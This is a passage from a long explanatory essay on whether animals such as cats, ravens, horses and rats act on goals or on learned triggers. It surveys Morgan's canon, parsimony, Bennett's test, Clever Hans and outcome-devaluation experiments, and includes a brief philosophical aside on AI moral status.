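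Morgan later added a qualification that people quote much less often. He wrote that the canon "by no means excludes" explaining an action by higher processes if "we already have independent evidence" that the animal has them. So if a cat had passed a good test for goals while hunting, the canon would give us no special reason to presume that its meow at a door was a triggered response.

Philosophers have mostly judged the evolutionary argument a failure. That an animal may lack a higher faculty doesn't make it probable, and if minds vary in every direction, an observer could overestimate or underestimate the animal. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think this verdict is too harsh. On their reading, the argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.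 If an ancestor of the cat could already produce some useful behaviour by learning from reward, then representing the outcome as well would have brought no further advantage there, so the behaviour gives us no reason to think that ability evolved. Clatterbuck and Sober are explaining Morgan more than defending him, and the argument has a gap. The ability might have evolved because it helped in hunting, and a cat could then use it to open doors too.

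Evolutionary history can also support the higher explanation. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* describes an argument that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal have both made. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees solve the same problem, and that humans do it by reasoning about causes. If chimpanzees do so too, one change in a common ancestor explains both species. If chimpanzees do it by association, evolution had to produce the behaviour twice, by different means. The argument favours causal reasoning in chimpanzees because that explanation requires fewer changes. It helps much less with ravens, because their ancestors split from ours roughly 300 million years ago and most of their closer relatives don't share the behaviour in question.

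### Follow the evidence, or favour the lower explanation

Fitzpatrick wants researchers to give up the canon. He notes that people use the name for several different rules. Some behaviourists treated it as a ban on explaining animal behaviour by mental states. Researchers now more often take it to mean that they should accept, at least provisionally, the lowest explanation that fits. A weaker version only forbids them to accept a higher explanation while a lower one remains available. Some teachers may intend it only as a warning, illustrated by the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements that people made without knowing it.

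Fitzpatrick argues that when the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, researchers can stay neutral instead of accepting the lower one. Sober had already complained, in a remark that Steward quotes, that the canon seems to license inferences where "no inferences can be drawn". Fitzpatrick's example is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who showed how some experiments on whether animals know what they know could have a less demanding explanation. Carruthers concluded, for the time being, that animals lack this ability, but his explanation supports only the weaker conclusion that those experiments haven't shown that animals have it.

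Fitzpatrick also thinks the rule would have slowed good research. Karl von Frisch spent decades gathering evidence that honeybees learn where food is from a returning bee's dance. Throughout that time there was a lower explanation, that the other bees followed the scent she brought back. A researcher who had accepted that explanation at the start might have had little reason to look closely at the dance.

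The weaker version, which only withholds belief, is more reasonable, and Fitzpatrick suspects most defenders have it in mind. He objects that nobody can rule out every lower explanation, so some sceptics demand experiments that no one could run. He also objects that this version requires extra evidence only for higher explanations. Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy had written that the canon makes psychologists "dig deeper" when they design experiments. Fitzpatrick replies that the psychologists who once explained all animal behaviour by conditioning should have dug deeper too.

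He would replace the canon with what he calls evidentialism, under which researchers accept an explanation of an animal's behaviour only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether those are higher or lower. The evidence isn't limited to behaviour. For example, a fruit fly's brain is so small that the fly probably can't monitor its own thinking, and a researcher can say so before running any experiment. Steward agrees with him, and concludes that when the evidence is even, researchers should stay agnostic and look for better evidence.

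Some of the canon's defenders don't want a general rule either. The encyclopedia describes a targeted use of it, in which researchers who already know that a species can learn by association should rule out that explanation before inferring something more sophisticated. That seems right for cats, which can certainly learn to call for a reward. But it is hard to see how this differs from evidentialism, because the known ability is itself evidence, enough to take the triggered account seriously but not to accept it.

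Working scientists seem to hold something like this mixed view. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey in which over 70% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. But many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly, and those who supported it mostly defended some principle they associated with it, such as parsimony.

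### The opposite error, and the wrong yardstick

Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, discuss "anthropectomy", the mistake of denying an animal a human trait that it has. Morgan worried less about this than about anthropomorphism, which is crediting an animal with a human trait that it lacks. Psychologists can commit anthropectomy because of how they use statistics. An experimenter usually begins with a null hypothesis, for instance that a cat chooses between two exits at random, and rejects it only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. This method guards better against reporting an effect that doesn't exist than against missing a real one. Andrews and Huss find that researchers are sometimes biased toward anthropectomy, but they don't think the method makes this bias inevitable.

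Researchers also make a mistake when they call "the cat only has triggers" the null hypothesis and then believe it until someone refutes it. *Not Null Enough* criticises this practice in psychology and ecology. A statistical null has a precise mathematical role, and an experimenter who fails to reject it need not conclude that it's true. "Only triggers" is a substantial claim about how the cat works, and calling it a null doesn't make it more likely.

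In *Morgan's Canon, meet Hume's Dictum*, Cameron Buckner (2013) objects to "anthropofabulation", his word for judging animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought. He wants researchers to take seriously David Hume's advice to try the same explanation on humans and animals when they do the same thing. For example, people go by eyes and posture to tell what someone else can see, so a chimpanzee's use of those cues doesn't show that it fails to understand what a rival can see. The same check is useful with the cat. People often open a door to go out without first comparing the garden with the sofa, so an owner shouldn't require that comparison before saying that her cat wants to go out.

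Requiring evidence for a goal counts against generous explanations of what people do as well as unkind ones, because people also act on triggers, as when a commuter drives to work on a Saturday out of habit.

In *Simple minds*, Cecilia Heyes (2012) defended associative explanations, with qualifications. Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between events, or between a situation and a response, according to experience. Heyes thinks many researchers have stopped considering it, even though it occurs across the animal kingdom and shapes a lot of complicated human behaviour. In one experiment she discusses, chimpanzees needed help to pull in a tray of food and came to choose the partner who was better at it. They might have understood what makes a good partner, or they might have come to prefer that partner because they had got more food after choosing it than after choosing the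 other.

But she doesn't think the associative account wins by default, and she thinks attempts to justify the canon by evolution or simplicity fail. She asks researchers to write out both accounts in enough detail that their predictions differ, and then to test those predictions. Fitzpatrick would have little objection to that. They differ mostly in which error they think psychologists are now more likely to make, and each may be right about different laboratories.

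### What "simple" could mean

People who call the triggered account simpler could be counting at least three things.

One measure of simplicity is how many kinds of process an account uses. One that relies only on learned links has fewer kinds than one that adds representations of outcomes, so the four rules for the cat are simpler in this sense. It's less clear that the count should matter when everyone agrees that the animal has both kinds, as with a person choosing between habit and deliberation.

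Another is the number of assumptions. Fitzpatrick notes that an associative account may need more assumptions about the animal's past experience. The four rules already rely on several. If the cat also scratches at windows and follows visitors into the hall, the account needs more links, each with its own history. Suppose four conditions affect how much a cat tries to get out: a long day indoors, rain, a recent fright in the garden and a bird on the lawn. If the cat has three ways of trying, linking each condition separately to each response takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. If the conditions all act on one internal state, which then drives the three responses, it takes only 4 + 3 = 7. In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller made this kind of argument about thirst in rats.

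The second arrangement is simpler, and it predicts that anything which changes one response will change the others too. But it doesn't establish a goal representation, because the state in the middle could be a general restlessness that makes all three responses more likely without representing the garden.

Adding an internal state can also make an account longer. A subordinate chimpanzee that reacts to a dominant one may act on a belief about the dominant animal's behaviour, or it may first form a further belief about what that animal is thinking. *Snipping or Editing?* discusses Sober's suggestion that the first account leaves out an intermediate step. Whether an extra internal state makes an account simpler therefore depends on how many separate links it replaces.

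Counting parameters matters because an account with many adjustable numbers can fit accidents in the data and then predict badly. In *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, Sober approaches the question through the statistics of choosing models, which deals with this risk. He points out that the canon is a preference for lower kinds of parameter, which is different from a preference for fewer parameters. Someone who counts parameters may end up favouring the explanation that includes a goal.

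The third candidate is computation. Looking up the stored strength of one response is quick, but planning can be slow, because three options at each of five steps give 3⁵ = 243 sequences to compare. However, an animal has to learn these stored strengths, often through many trials, whereas a planner could work out a new sequence from what it already knows about the steps. So the triggered account requires less computation when the cat acts but may require more over its life.

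### Ravens with a tool for later

A study of ravens shows how much depends on these differences. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath worked with five ravens that had learned to open a puzzle box with a particular tool to get food. The experimenters showed a raven the box without giving it the tool, then took the box away. An hour later they offered a tray with the tool among several objects that wouldn't work, and 15 minutes after that they brought the box back. The ravens nearly always chose the tool, and they opened the box with it in about 86% of trials. When they instead had to pick out a token that a person would later exchange for food, they succeeded about 78% of the time. They still did well when the wait was 17 hours, and they often chose the tool over a smaller piece of food that they could eat at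 once.

Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan for events they can't currently perceive. Some birds store food for later, but that could be a specialised instinct. Ravens don't use tools or barter in the wild, so an instinct for either seemed unlikely.

Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learning model that doesn't look ahead. It resembles the formula for the strength of the cat's meow, with one addition:

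V ← V + a(r + w − V)

Here w is the value the animal has learned to attach to the situation its response brings about. The model learns w in the same way, from whatever usually comes next, so value spreads backwards from the food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Money is an example, since people will work for it even though they can't eat it.

During training, a raven that puts the tool into the box gets food, so being at the box with the tool becomes valuable. Picking up the tool has often led to that situation, so it becomes valuable too. The other objects haven't led to food. When the tray arrives, the model raven takes the tool because of the value it acquired in training, when food followed soon afterwards, without needing to represent the box coming back. It will also choose the tool over a small piece of food if the tool has acquired a higher value.

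Lind's simulations reproduced the main pattern of the ravens' choices and of the apes' choices in an earlier experiment on saving tools. He concluded only that we cannot rule out that associative learning fully explains the results. Whether his account is simpler again depends on what one counts. It involves fewer kinds of process and needs little computation at the tray, but it depends on the details of the training, which must have made the tool valuable enough for the animal to choose it over both the other objects and the snack.

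A better experiment would make two tools equally valuable and then show the raven which box it was going to need. In its simplest form, Lind's model would not predict a preference for the right tool. Markus Böckle and colleagues (2020) tried something close to this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The crows saw one of two baited devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and reached the device ten minutes after that. They chose the right tool for the device they had seen, and passed over one that had been useful before. Someone who thinks the crows were only responding to triggers could count the memory of the device as a stimulus, but would then have to explain how the crows had learned which tool to take for each device.

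### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule makes it easier to see what each of these results is worth. It gives the probability of a goal after some observation as

P(goal | observation) = P(observation | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(observation)

where the last term adds up the ways the observation could have come about, with a goal or without one. All the numbers below are invented. Let the probability that the cat has a goal start at 0.3, with 0.7 for triggers alone.

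Suppose the cat meows at the closed door, which has a probability of 0.9 on either account. The updated probability is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3, the same as before. Another thousand meows of the same kind wouldn't change it, even if the owner found them convincing.

Now someone opens the low window. Suppose the cat goes through it with probability 0.8 if it wants to be outside, and 0.2 if the door was triggering the meow, since some cats investigate any gap. If it goes through, the probability that it has a goal becomes 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. If it stays at the door and meows, the probability falls to about 0.10. A positive result from a second, independent test with the same probabilities would raise 0.63 to about 0.87.

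Only the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2 matters, and Lind's simulation can change it. Suppose someone thought the ravens' choices were four times as likely with planning as without it, and so raised her probability that ravens plan from 0.3 to 0.63. If Lind persuades her that associative learning would produce the same choices just as often, the ratio drops to one and she should go back to 0.3. She has no reason to go lower, because a model that reproduces a result removes the support the result seemed to give but doesn't provide evidence that the ravens can't plan.

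The example also shows where someone could put the canon. A person who thinks goals are rare in animals might start at 0.05, and the cat's trip through the window would bring her only to about 0.17. That's legitimate if she has grounds for the 0.05, such as what we know of the animal's brain or its relatives. Fitzpatrick's complaint is about choosing a low number for every species in advance. (He would say the same of a high one.)

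### What a mistake costs

A probability of 0.63 doesn't tell anyone what to do. That depends on which mistake would be worse. Acting as if the cat has a goal is the better bet when the probability of a goal is greater than

cost of a false yes ÷ (cost of a false yes + cost of a false no)

People who agree entirely about the evidence for a goal can still set different thresholds for acting on it. A scientist may think that reporting a goal that isn't there, and leading other laboratories to look for it, is nine times as bad as missing a real one. Her threshold is then a probability of 0.9, which the evidence about the cat doesn't reach. Someone deciding whether to let the cat out may think that ignoring a real want is nine times as bad as opening the door unnecessarily, so his threshold is 0.1.

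Someone who only wants to predict the cat may not need to choose between the two explanations. With the invented numbers, the chance that the cat will use the window again is 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2, or about 0.58, assuming it hasn't learned anything from its first trip. A cat-sitter who lives beside a busy road should shut the window even if the probability were much lower. Morgan similarly thought that farmers and horse-breakers could explain animals as they would explain people, because this was good enough for their purposes. He asked for more only in science.

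He also thought that underrating an animal did little harm compared with underrating a neighbour. That is hard to accept for farm animals, whose living conditions depend on what people believe they want. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long required far less evidence in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), where they argued that even a one in a thousand chance of consciousness is enough for a being to deserve some moral consideration.

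Having a goal is different from being conscious, and from being sentient, which means being capable of feelings that are good or bad for whoever has them. The difference may hardly matter in practice for a cat, because there is strong independent evidence that mammals feel pain, but it matters much more for machines. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways an AI system might come to matter morally for its own sake. It might be conscious, or it might be "robustly agentic", meaning that it pursues goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. The paper claims only that either is a realistic possibility in the near future. Robust agency also requires much more than the four rules or a thermostat, and probably more than a single represented outcome.

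The case for agency without sentience depends on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when one gets what one wants, a system with real desires could be better or worse off even if it felt nothing. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some agents built on language models may already have desires and welfare, according to leading theories of each. Adrià Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* (2025) that if advanced systems have welfare, restricting what they do and training them by reward and punishment could both harm them.

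Many philosophers reply that nothing can matter to a being that has no experiences. David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, conscious beings who have projects but feel no pleasure or pain, and thinks it would obviously be wrong to kill one for a small convenience. Someone who agrees gives up the idea that moral concern requires sentience (the capacity for pleasure or pain), but can still hold that it requires consciousness. The thought experiment therefore doesn't directly support the stronger claim that an agent with no experience at all deserves moral concern.

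Another objection is that the agency route includes too much, since companies and chess programs also pursue goals. Long, Sebo and colleagues can answer that robust agency requires more than that, but the more they require, the harder it is to show that any machine has it. They also acknowledge that concern for machines that have no interests could take money and attention from people and animals, and could make it harder to shut down or retrain a dangerous system.

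Experiments can remove only some of the doubt about whether a machine deserves moral concern, as another calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a machine feels nothing, the probability that it is robustly agentic is 0.63, and someone gives a probability of 0.1 to the view that such agency is enough for moral concern. The probability that the machine matters for its own sake is then about 0.06, far above one in a thousand. Perfect evidence of its agency would raise that only to 0.1, because the remaining doubt is about ethics.

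## Vary the situation and look for a single trigger

The open window was useful in the calculation because the cat's chance of going through it differed between the two explanations. Jonathan Bennett first proposed a general way of finding such situations in 1964, and later described it for people who study animals. He compares all the situations in which an animal does the same thing and asks what they have in common.

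### Too many beliefs and desires

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, explains why a single act is not enough to show what an animal wants or believes. An animal that climbs a tree may want warmth and think there is a fire up there, want food and think the treetop is edible, or want a mate and think there is one in the branches. Anyone can make up such a pair of desire and belief for any act, and then an unrelated pair for the next. These explanations predict nothing, because what the animal supposedly wanted this morning doesn't limit what it wants this afternoon.

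Bennett narrows the choice by tying beliefs to what the animal can sense. He also assumes that its desires stay much the same unless something observable changes them, such as a large meal. If an owner says that her cat wants to go out and thinks she will open the door, she must then say what the cat saw or heard that would make it think so. She must also expect the cat to want to go out tomorrow if conditions are similar.

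### What the situations have in common

Bennett's example of a triggered response is an animal that waves its tentacles and draws them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. This may well bring it food, but the presence of the chemical is enough to identify every situation in which the animal waves. Bennett therefore sees no reason to say that the animal wants food or thinks that waving will bring some.

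Suppose an animal digs in one place, climbs in another and lifts a lid in a third, and these situations have no sight, sound or smell in common. All they share is that the animal can do something in each that will get it food. We can't describe what they have in common without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this justifies explaining the behaviour by saying that the animal wants food and thinks that what it does will get it.

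To test for a single trigger, Bennett suggests presenting the suspected stimulus in different circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour still follows. Other stimuli may produce it too, and the more of them there are, the more reason there is to look for something that unites them. There may be nothing, or every situation may have included a stimulus that the observer missed, such as a faint smell or a high-pitched sound. If the only common factor is that each situation gave the animal evidence of, say, a nearby predator, Bennett credits the animal with thinking that there is a predator nearby. He doesn't need Morgan's canon to choose between a single trigger and a thought, because the two explanations predict different behaviour. But he suspects that definite answers will always require experiments as well as observation in the wild.

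The rule as stated would apply only to animals that never make mistakes. A cat that walks into a clean glass door is not in a situation where walking forward will take it outside. Bennett handles this with what he calls a comparison set. For any one act, the set contains the situations that are similar in relevant ways to the animal's actual one, given its senses, and in which the animal could do something that would bring about the outcome. The animal has to move in a way that would bring about the outcome, or would be likely to, if its situation belonged to the set. The glass looks like an open doorway, and walking through an open doorway would take the cat outside, so the collision counts as evidence that the cat has the goal of getting outside.

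This allowance is necessary but easy to abuse, because a determined owner can find some similarity between any failure and a success. She should test separately what the cat can tell apart, and use that to decide what counts as similar. If the cat avoids the same glass once there are smears on it, its failure at the clean pane was probably a real mistake.

Bennett looks for the common factor in the situations, or inputs, and not in the movements, or outputs. If an animal gives the same warning call after many different sights, sounds and smells that are all signs of a predator, that is good enough evidence for him, even though the call never varies. He thinks the reverse case could not occur. If the same smell made an animal run on one occasion, climb on another and dig on a third, and each movement was the one that got it food, it could only have chosen correctly by magic, unless something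 else it sensed was different each time. So an owner who is impressed that her cat sometimes meows, sometimes scratches and sometimes fetches her should look for what differed between those occasions.

### Can a long list of triggers pass the test?

A list of learned triggers can have the common factor that Bennett is looking for. Suppose a cat has got outside by meowing at the back door, pawing at a loose screen and sitting on the porch step until a neighbour came. These situations may have nothing in common except that the cat could do something in each that would get it out. But reward would have produced the same list of triggers, because each response became stronger when it led outside. The outcome explains why each trigger is on the list, even if nothing in the cat represents that outcome.

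Familiar situations therefore can't settle the matter. The cat has to face a new situation, for which it has no entry, and only its first response counts, because it may learn from that one. Even then, the new situation may resemble an old one closely enough to trigger the old response.

The number of new situations needed depends on how well the list would do by luck or resemblance. Start again from an invented probability of 0.3 that the cat has a goal, and suppose that a cat with a goal does the appropriate thing in a new situation with probability 0.8. If a cat with only a list would do it with probability 0.2, three successes in a row raise the probability of a goal above 0.9. If the list would manage 0.4, it takes five. If the new situations are so much like the old ones that the list would manage 0.7, it takes 23. Failures matter too. With the middle figure, four successes and one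 failure leave the probability at about 0.70. (All this assumes that the tests are independent. Five open windows in the same wall are closer to one test than to five.)

Suppose the cat passes. Bennett maintains that its desire to be outside then explains what it does, though not by naming a cause, since he expects the causes to be events in the brain. He imagines a physiologist who knows an animal's brain well enough to predict that, when a predator appears, it will go towards a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will get a good enough grip to escape. Someone who knows only what the animal wants and thinks may not be able to predict whether it will climb or lie still, but can see a pattern that the physiologist misses, which is that it will do something to improve its chances of escape.

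It is less clear whether we can infer anything about the inside of the animal from this pattern, and Bennett leaves the question open. He imagines finding thousands of separate mechanisms in an animal's brain, each linking one input to one output, with no single item responsible for the whole pattern. When he asks whether we would still say that the animal had the belief, he is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?" This seems to conflict with his verdict on the thermostat, where one simple mechanism was enough to rule out a goal, but it follows from his rule, because thousands of mechanisms don't provide a simpler description to replace the one that mentions the goal.

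The difference hardly matters for predicting what the cat will do. But an animal with Bennett's thousands of mechanisms would have no representation of a goal, so passing his test is evidence of one only to the extent that such an animal would probably have failed.

### How Pfungst found the trigger for Clever Hans

Some triggers are hard to notice even for people who are looking for them. In 1904 a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read, and name dates, all by tapping his foot. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed in these abilities and let other people question the horse. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes looking for another explanation by changing one condition at a time.

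Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. When someone showed Hans a number on a card that no person present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests. When the questioner knew the number, he was right in 98% of 42 tests. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the questioners knew the answer, he got 29 out of 31.

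Hans therefore needed something from the questioner. To find out which sense he used, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the difference. Earlier tests with smaller blinders were misleading, because it was often unclear whether Hans was peering round them. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as tests without sight, which made Hans seem to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

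Pfungst eventually found the signals by watching von Osten. Questioners gave them without knowing it. After asking a question, they leaned slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

Pfungst then produced the signals on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests, whether or not anyone had asked him a question. If Pfungst told him to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. This is stronger evidence than the blinders gave, because it shows that the movement alone was enough to make Hans tap. The signal also explained why Hans tapped faster when the answwas a large number, which people had taken as a sign of intelligence. He tapped faster the further forward the questioner leaned, and von Osten leaned further forward for large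 numbers.

The experiments showed that Hans was not doing arithmetic, but not that he had no goals. When the blinders hid the questioner, he strained to see round them and tore at the lines if anyone tried to tie him. When Pfungst stood further back than usual, Hans moved backwards until he had the view he was used to. These movements differed, but each tended to bring the questioner into sight. Hans may have wanted to see the person who gave him bread and carrots, or losing sight of the questioner may simply have set off whatever movement had restored the view before, and Pfungst was not trying to find out which.

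### Five variations for the cat

The same approach works for a cat at the back door. The table compares a cat that wants to be outside with a cat that follows the four rules. Under those rules, the cat meows at a closed door when a person is in sight or earshot and walks through an open one.

| Variation | The cat wants to be outside | The cat follows the four rules |
|---|---|---|
| The door is already ajar | Pushes through without meowing, if it knows that doors give way | Walks through if the gap looks open to it; meows if the door looks closed |
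| Nobody is home | Doesn't meow, if it knows that only people open doors; may try other ways out | Doesn't meow, because there is no person |
| The only person at home is asleep near the door | Goes to the sleeper and tries to wake them, or waits | Meows at the door as usual |
| Another exit is open in plain view | Leaves by that exit | Stays at the closed door and meows |
| An unfamiliar door, in a house whose smells are no longer new | Meows if it has seen a garden behind the door, but not if it has seen a cupboard | Meows in either case |

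Using a camera to watch the cat when nobody is home tests only a simpler explanation, that the closed door alone triggers the meow. The owner learns little from leaving the door ajar unless she knows whether the gap looks open to the cat.

Testing with a sleeping person is more useful, because someone is present but unlikely to respond. If the cat leaves the door and paws at the sleeper's face, the four rules can't explain it, though a fifth rule could if pawing has woken people before. The other exit and the unfamiliar door are the best tests, if both are new to the cat.

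The owner also has to watch for a hidden trigger when she uses the unfamiliar door. A draught of garden air under the door could make the cat meow without it thinking about what is behind the door. To check, she could seal the gap or let the same air in under the cupboard door.

The owner may herself be a hidden trigger. Like von Osten, who leaned forward without knowing it, she may glance at the door or shift in her chair just before the cat meows. Someone else should therefore set up each variation, ideally without the owner knowing which exit is open. The owner should also decide in advance what to count. *Impact of Living Environment on Attachment Behaviour in Domestic Cats*, a recent study, recorded a cat as being at the door when it was less than a body length away and facing the exit, and recorded vocalising separately. This avoids counting a cat that is only waiting as one that is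 asking.

### Is the cat asking someone?

A meow at the door might also be a request to a person. Researchers who study communication in apes and infants often look for three signs that a signal is intentional. The ape or infant uses the signal more when someone is there to notice, keeps using it until it gets a result, and changes it if it fails.

A triggered account can predict all three. A person's presence can be part of the stimulus, and Skinner's pigeons were persistent too. Even the change of signal can come from the learning formula. Suppose that meowing has a strength of 0.9 and pawing at the owner's leg a strength of 0.5, and that the cat does whichever is stronger. Each time the owner ignores a meow, the strength of meowing falls by a fifth, to 0.72, then 0.58, then 0.46. After three failures the cat starts pawing. To an observer, the cat would seem to have switched because the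 owner hadn't understood.

A better test is whether the new signal fits the reason the first one failed. If the owner has her back turned, a cat that wants her help should move to where she can see it. If she is looking at the cat but brings it food, it should leave the food and go back to the door. To explain both behaviors as triggered responses, we have to assume that the cat learned a separate response to each kind of failure.

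Few studies of cats come close to this. Miklósi, Pongrácz and colleagues (2005) put food where cats and dogs couldn't reach it, and watched whether the animals would show an owner who didn't know where it was. The cats looked at their owners later and less often than the dogs did, and looked back and forth between owner and food less often.

*Feline communication strategies when presented with an unsolvable task* (Zhang, Needham and colleagues, 2021) varied both whether the cat could solve the problem and whether its caregiver was paying attention. The caregiver put a treat in a container with a loose lid, and afterwards repeated this with the lid sealed. During each two-minute test she stood about two metres away and either looked at the cat or stared at a stopwatch. Of the 75 cats that began the selection process, 26 completed the experiment, 13 with a caregiver who looked at them and 13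 with one who didn't. The cats looked back and forth between the caregiver and the container more often when the lid was sealed, an average of 0.75 times per test compared with 0.33 when it was loose. They first looked at the caregiver after about 10 seconds when she was looking at them, and after about 34 seconds when she was looking at the stopwatch.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cats intentionally direct behaviour at people to get things they can't reach, and take into account whether the person is paying attention. The results fit this conclusion, but could also come from triggered responses. The caregiver had been giving the cats treats, so her face had often come before food, and the cats may just look sooner at a face turned towards them. When the lid wouldn't open, they could have switched from pawing at it to other learned responses, such as looking at her. The sealed container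 also always came second, so the order of the tests may explain some of the difference. Neither the sealed lid nor the caregiver's attention significantly changed how many times the cats meowed. This gives little support to the idea that a meow is a request that the cat adjusts to its audience, though with only 26 cats the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

A cat that looks back and forth may be checking how its owner reacts rather than making a request. In *Social referencing and cat-human communication* (2015), researchers looked for this behaviour in cats facing a potentially frightening object. How cats respond to being looked at seems to depend on food. *The Gaze Communications Between Dogs/Cats and Humans*, a review, describes one experiment in which cats took more food from people who looked at them while calling their names than from people who called without looking.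 In another experiment, which involved no feeding, cats looked at a familiar person for less time when she was looking at them. A cat that had learned about meals and stares separately would respond in both of these ways.

More recently, researchers in Hungary tested whether cats would help someone search for something. In *Dogs' behaviour is more similar to that of children*, an experimenter hid an object while a cat, a dog or a toddler watched, and the animal's owner or the child's parent then looked for it without asking for help. According to Scientific American's *Science confirms*, more than half the dogs and nearly half the toddlers indicated where the object was by the last of these trials, but the cats never approached it and rarely indicated where it was. When the experimenter instead hid the subject's favourite treat or toy, the three groups no longer differed.

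So the cats could indicate a place, and seemed to do so mainly when they wanted what was there. A goal easily explains this, but so does a history in which the cats got treats by looking at people near a hidden treat and got nothing by looking at them near a household object. To tell these explanations apart, one could hide something the cat has only just come to like and has never got from a person.

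*Greeting Vocalizations in Domestic Cats Are More Frequent With Male Caregivers* (Demirbaş, Kerman and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the meow at the door. The researchers filmed 31 cats at home and recorded how they greeted their caregivers over 100 seconds. On average the cats meowed 4.3 times at men and 1.8 times at women, according to *Study on Cats Talking Different to Men and Women*, an article on a cat website. ScienceAlert reports that of 22 kinds of behaviour, only vocalising differed with the caregiver's sex. One difference among so many measures could be a fluke, so someone should repeat the study.

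The explanation in the paper requires only learned responses, though one of the researchers told Live Science that the result shows cats "are not automata". The researchers suggest that men may need more obvious meowing before they notice what a cat needs, and that a man's eventual response reinforces the meowing. If a man reacts only after the fourth meow, he rewards a run of four. The cat could learn to meow four times without any idea of what men notice, and the sight of a man could trigger the meowing without the cat thinking about what it will bring.

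The study compared cats in different households, which may differ in many other ways. An experiment could instead use the same cat with two unfamiliar people, one who responds to the first meow and one who responds only to the fourth. Both explanations predict that the cat will come to meow more at the slower person. They predict different behavior when that person first wears headphones, if the cat has already seen that people wearing them respond to touch but not to sound. If the cat is asking for something, it should go over and touch the person, but if the person triggers its meowing, it should keep meowing, at least at first.

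## Change what the outcome is worth

Putting a cat in new situations tests whether it can find another way to the same outcome. An experimenter can also keep the situation the same and change how much the cat wants the outcome. This is roughly what happened to the cat that met a strange dog in the garden and then went back to its familiar door. Psychologists developed a much stricter version of this test with rats, levers and food pellets.

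### A desire and a belief

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by what it wants and believes. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a pellet, the desire criterion requires that the pressing depend on what the pellet is worth to the rat now. The belief criterion requires that the pressing depend on the rat's knowledge that it brings the pellet. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) adds that the desire and the belief must combine rationally, so that the rat presses because it wants the pellet and believes pressing is a way to get it.

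Each criterion excludes cases that the other would allow. If hunger made a rat press any lever it saw, the rat would press less after a meal, so it would seem to meet the desire criterion even though it knew nothing about what levers do. Another rat might know that pressing brings pellets but keep pressing when pellets make it sick, in which case its knowledge would have no influence on the pressing.

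Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, use "belief" for a representation of which states of the world are most probable and "desire" for a representation of which are most valuable. Neither has to be a sentence, so both words can apply to a rat. Learning researchers now define goal-directed action as action that depends on both kinds of representation, as *Hierarchical Action Control* explains.

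The experiments also need independent evidence of what the animal wants. Otherwise they face Bennett's difficulty, that anyone can rescue a claim about what an animal wants by changing the claim about what it thinks. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of Joe, who is carrying an umbrella. If the umbrella is the only evidence that Joe expects rain, his expectation can't explain why he is carrying it. But if he has also warned his friends about the weather and set his houseplants out in the yard, there is independent evidence for the belief. With a rat, the experimenter can get independent evidence for the desire by checking whether it still eats pellets from a bowl before testing whether it will work for them.

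### How to spoil a rat's food

Outcome devaluation means making an outcome less wanted, then testing whether the action that used to produce it declines before the animal gets any new feedback. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and either lets it eat pellets until full or gives it pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

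The test must withhold the pellets because delivering them could teach the rat to stop pressing even if it had no goal. Suppose the rat represents no outcome at all and its pressing has a strength of V = 0.9. The learning formula from the cat's four rules is V ← V + a(r − V), with a = 0.2 here. If the test delivered pellets that now disgust the rat, each press would bring a bad result, say r = −1. The strength would fall to 0.52 after one press, 0.22 after two, and below zero after three. The rat would soon stop pressing, and the experimenter would mistake a triggered response for a goal.

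With the lever disconnected, r is 0, so the strength falls by a fifth with each press. It falls in the same way for a rat that still likes pellets. The experimenter therefore compares the two rats. If the rat that now dislikes pellets presses less from the start, it can't have learned this from the lever. It must have combined two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

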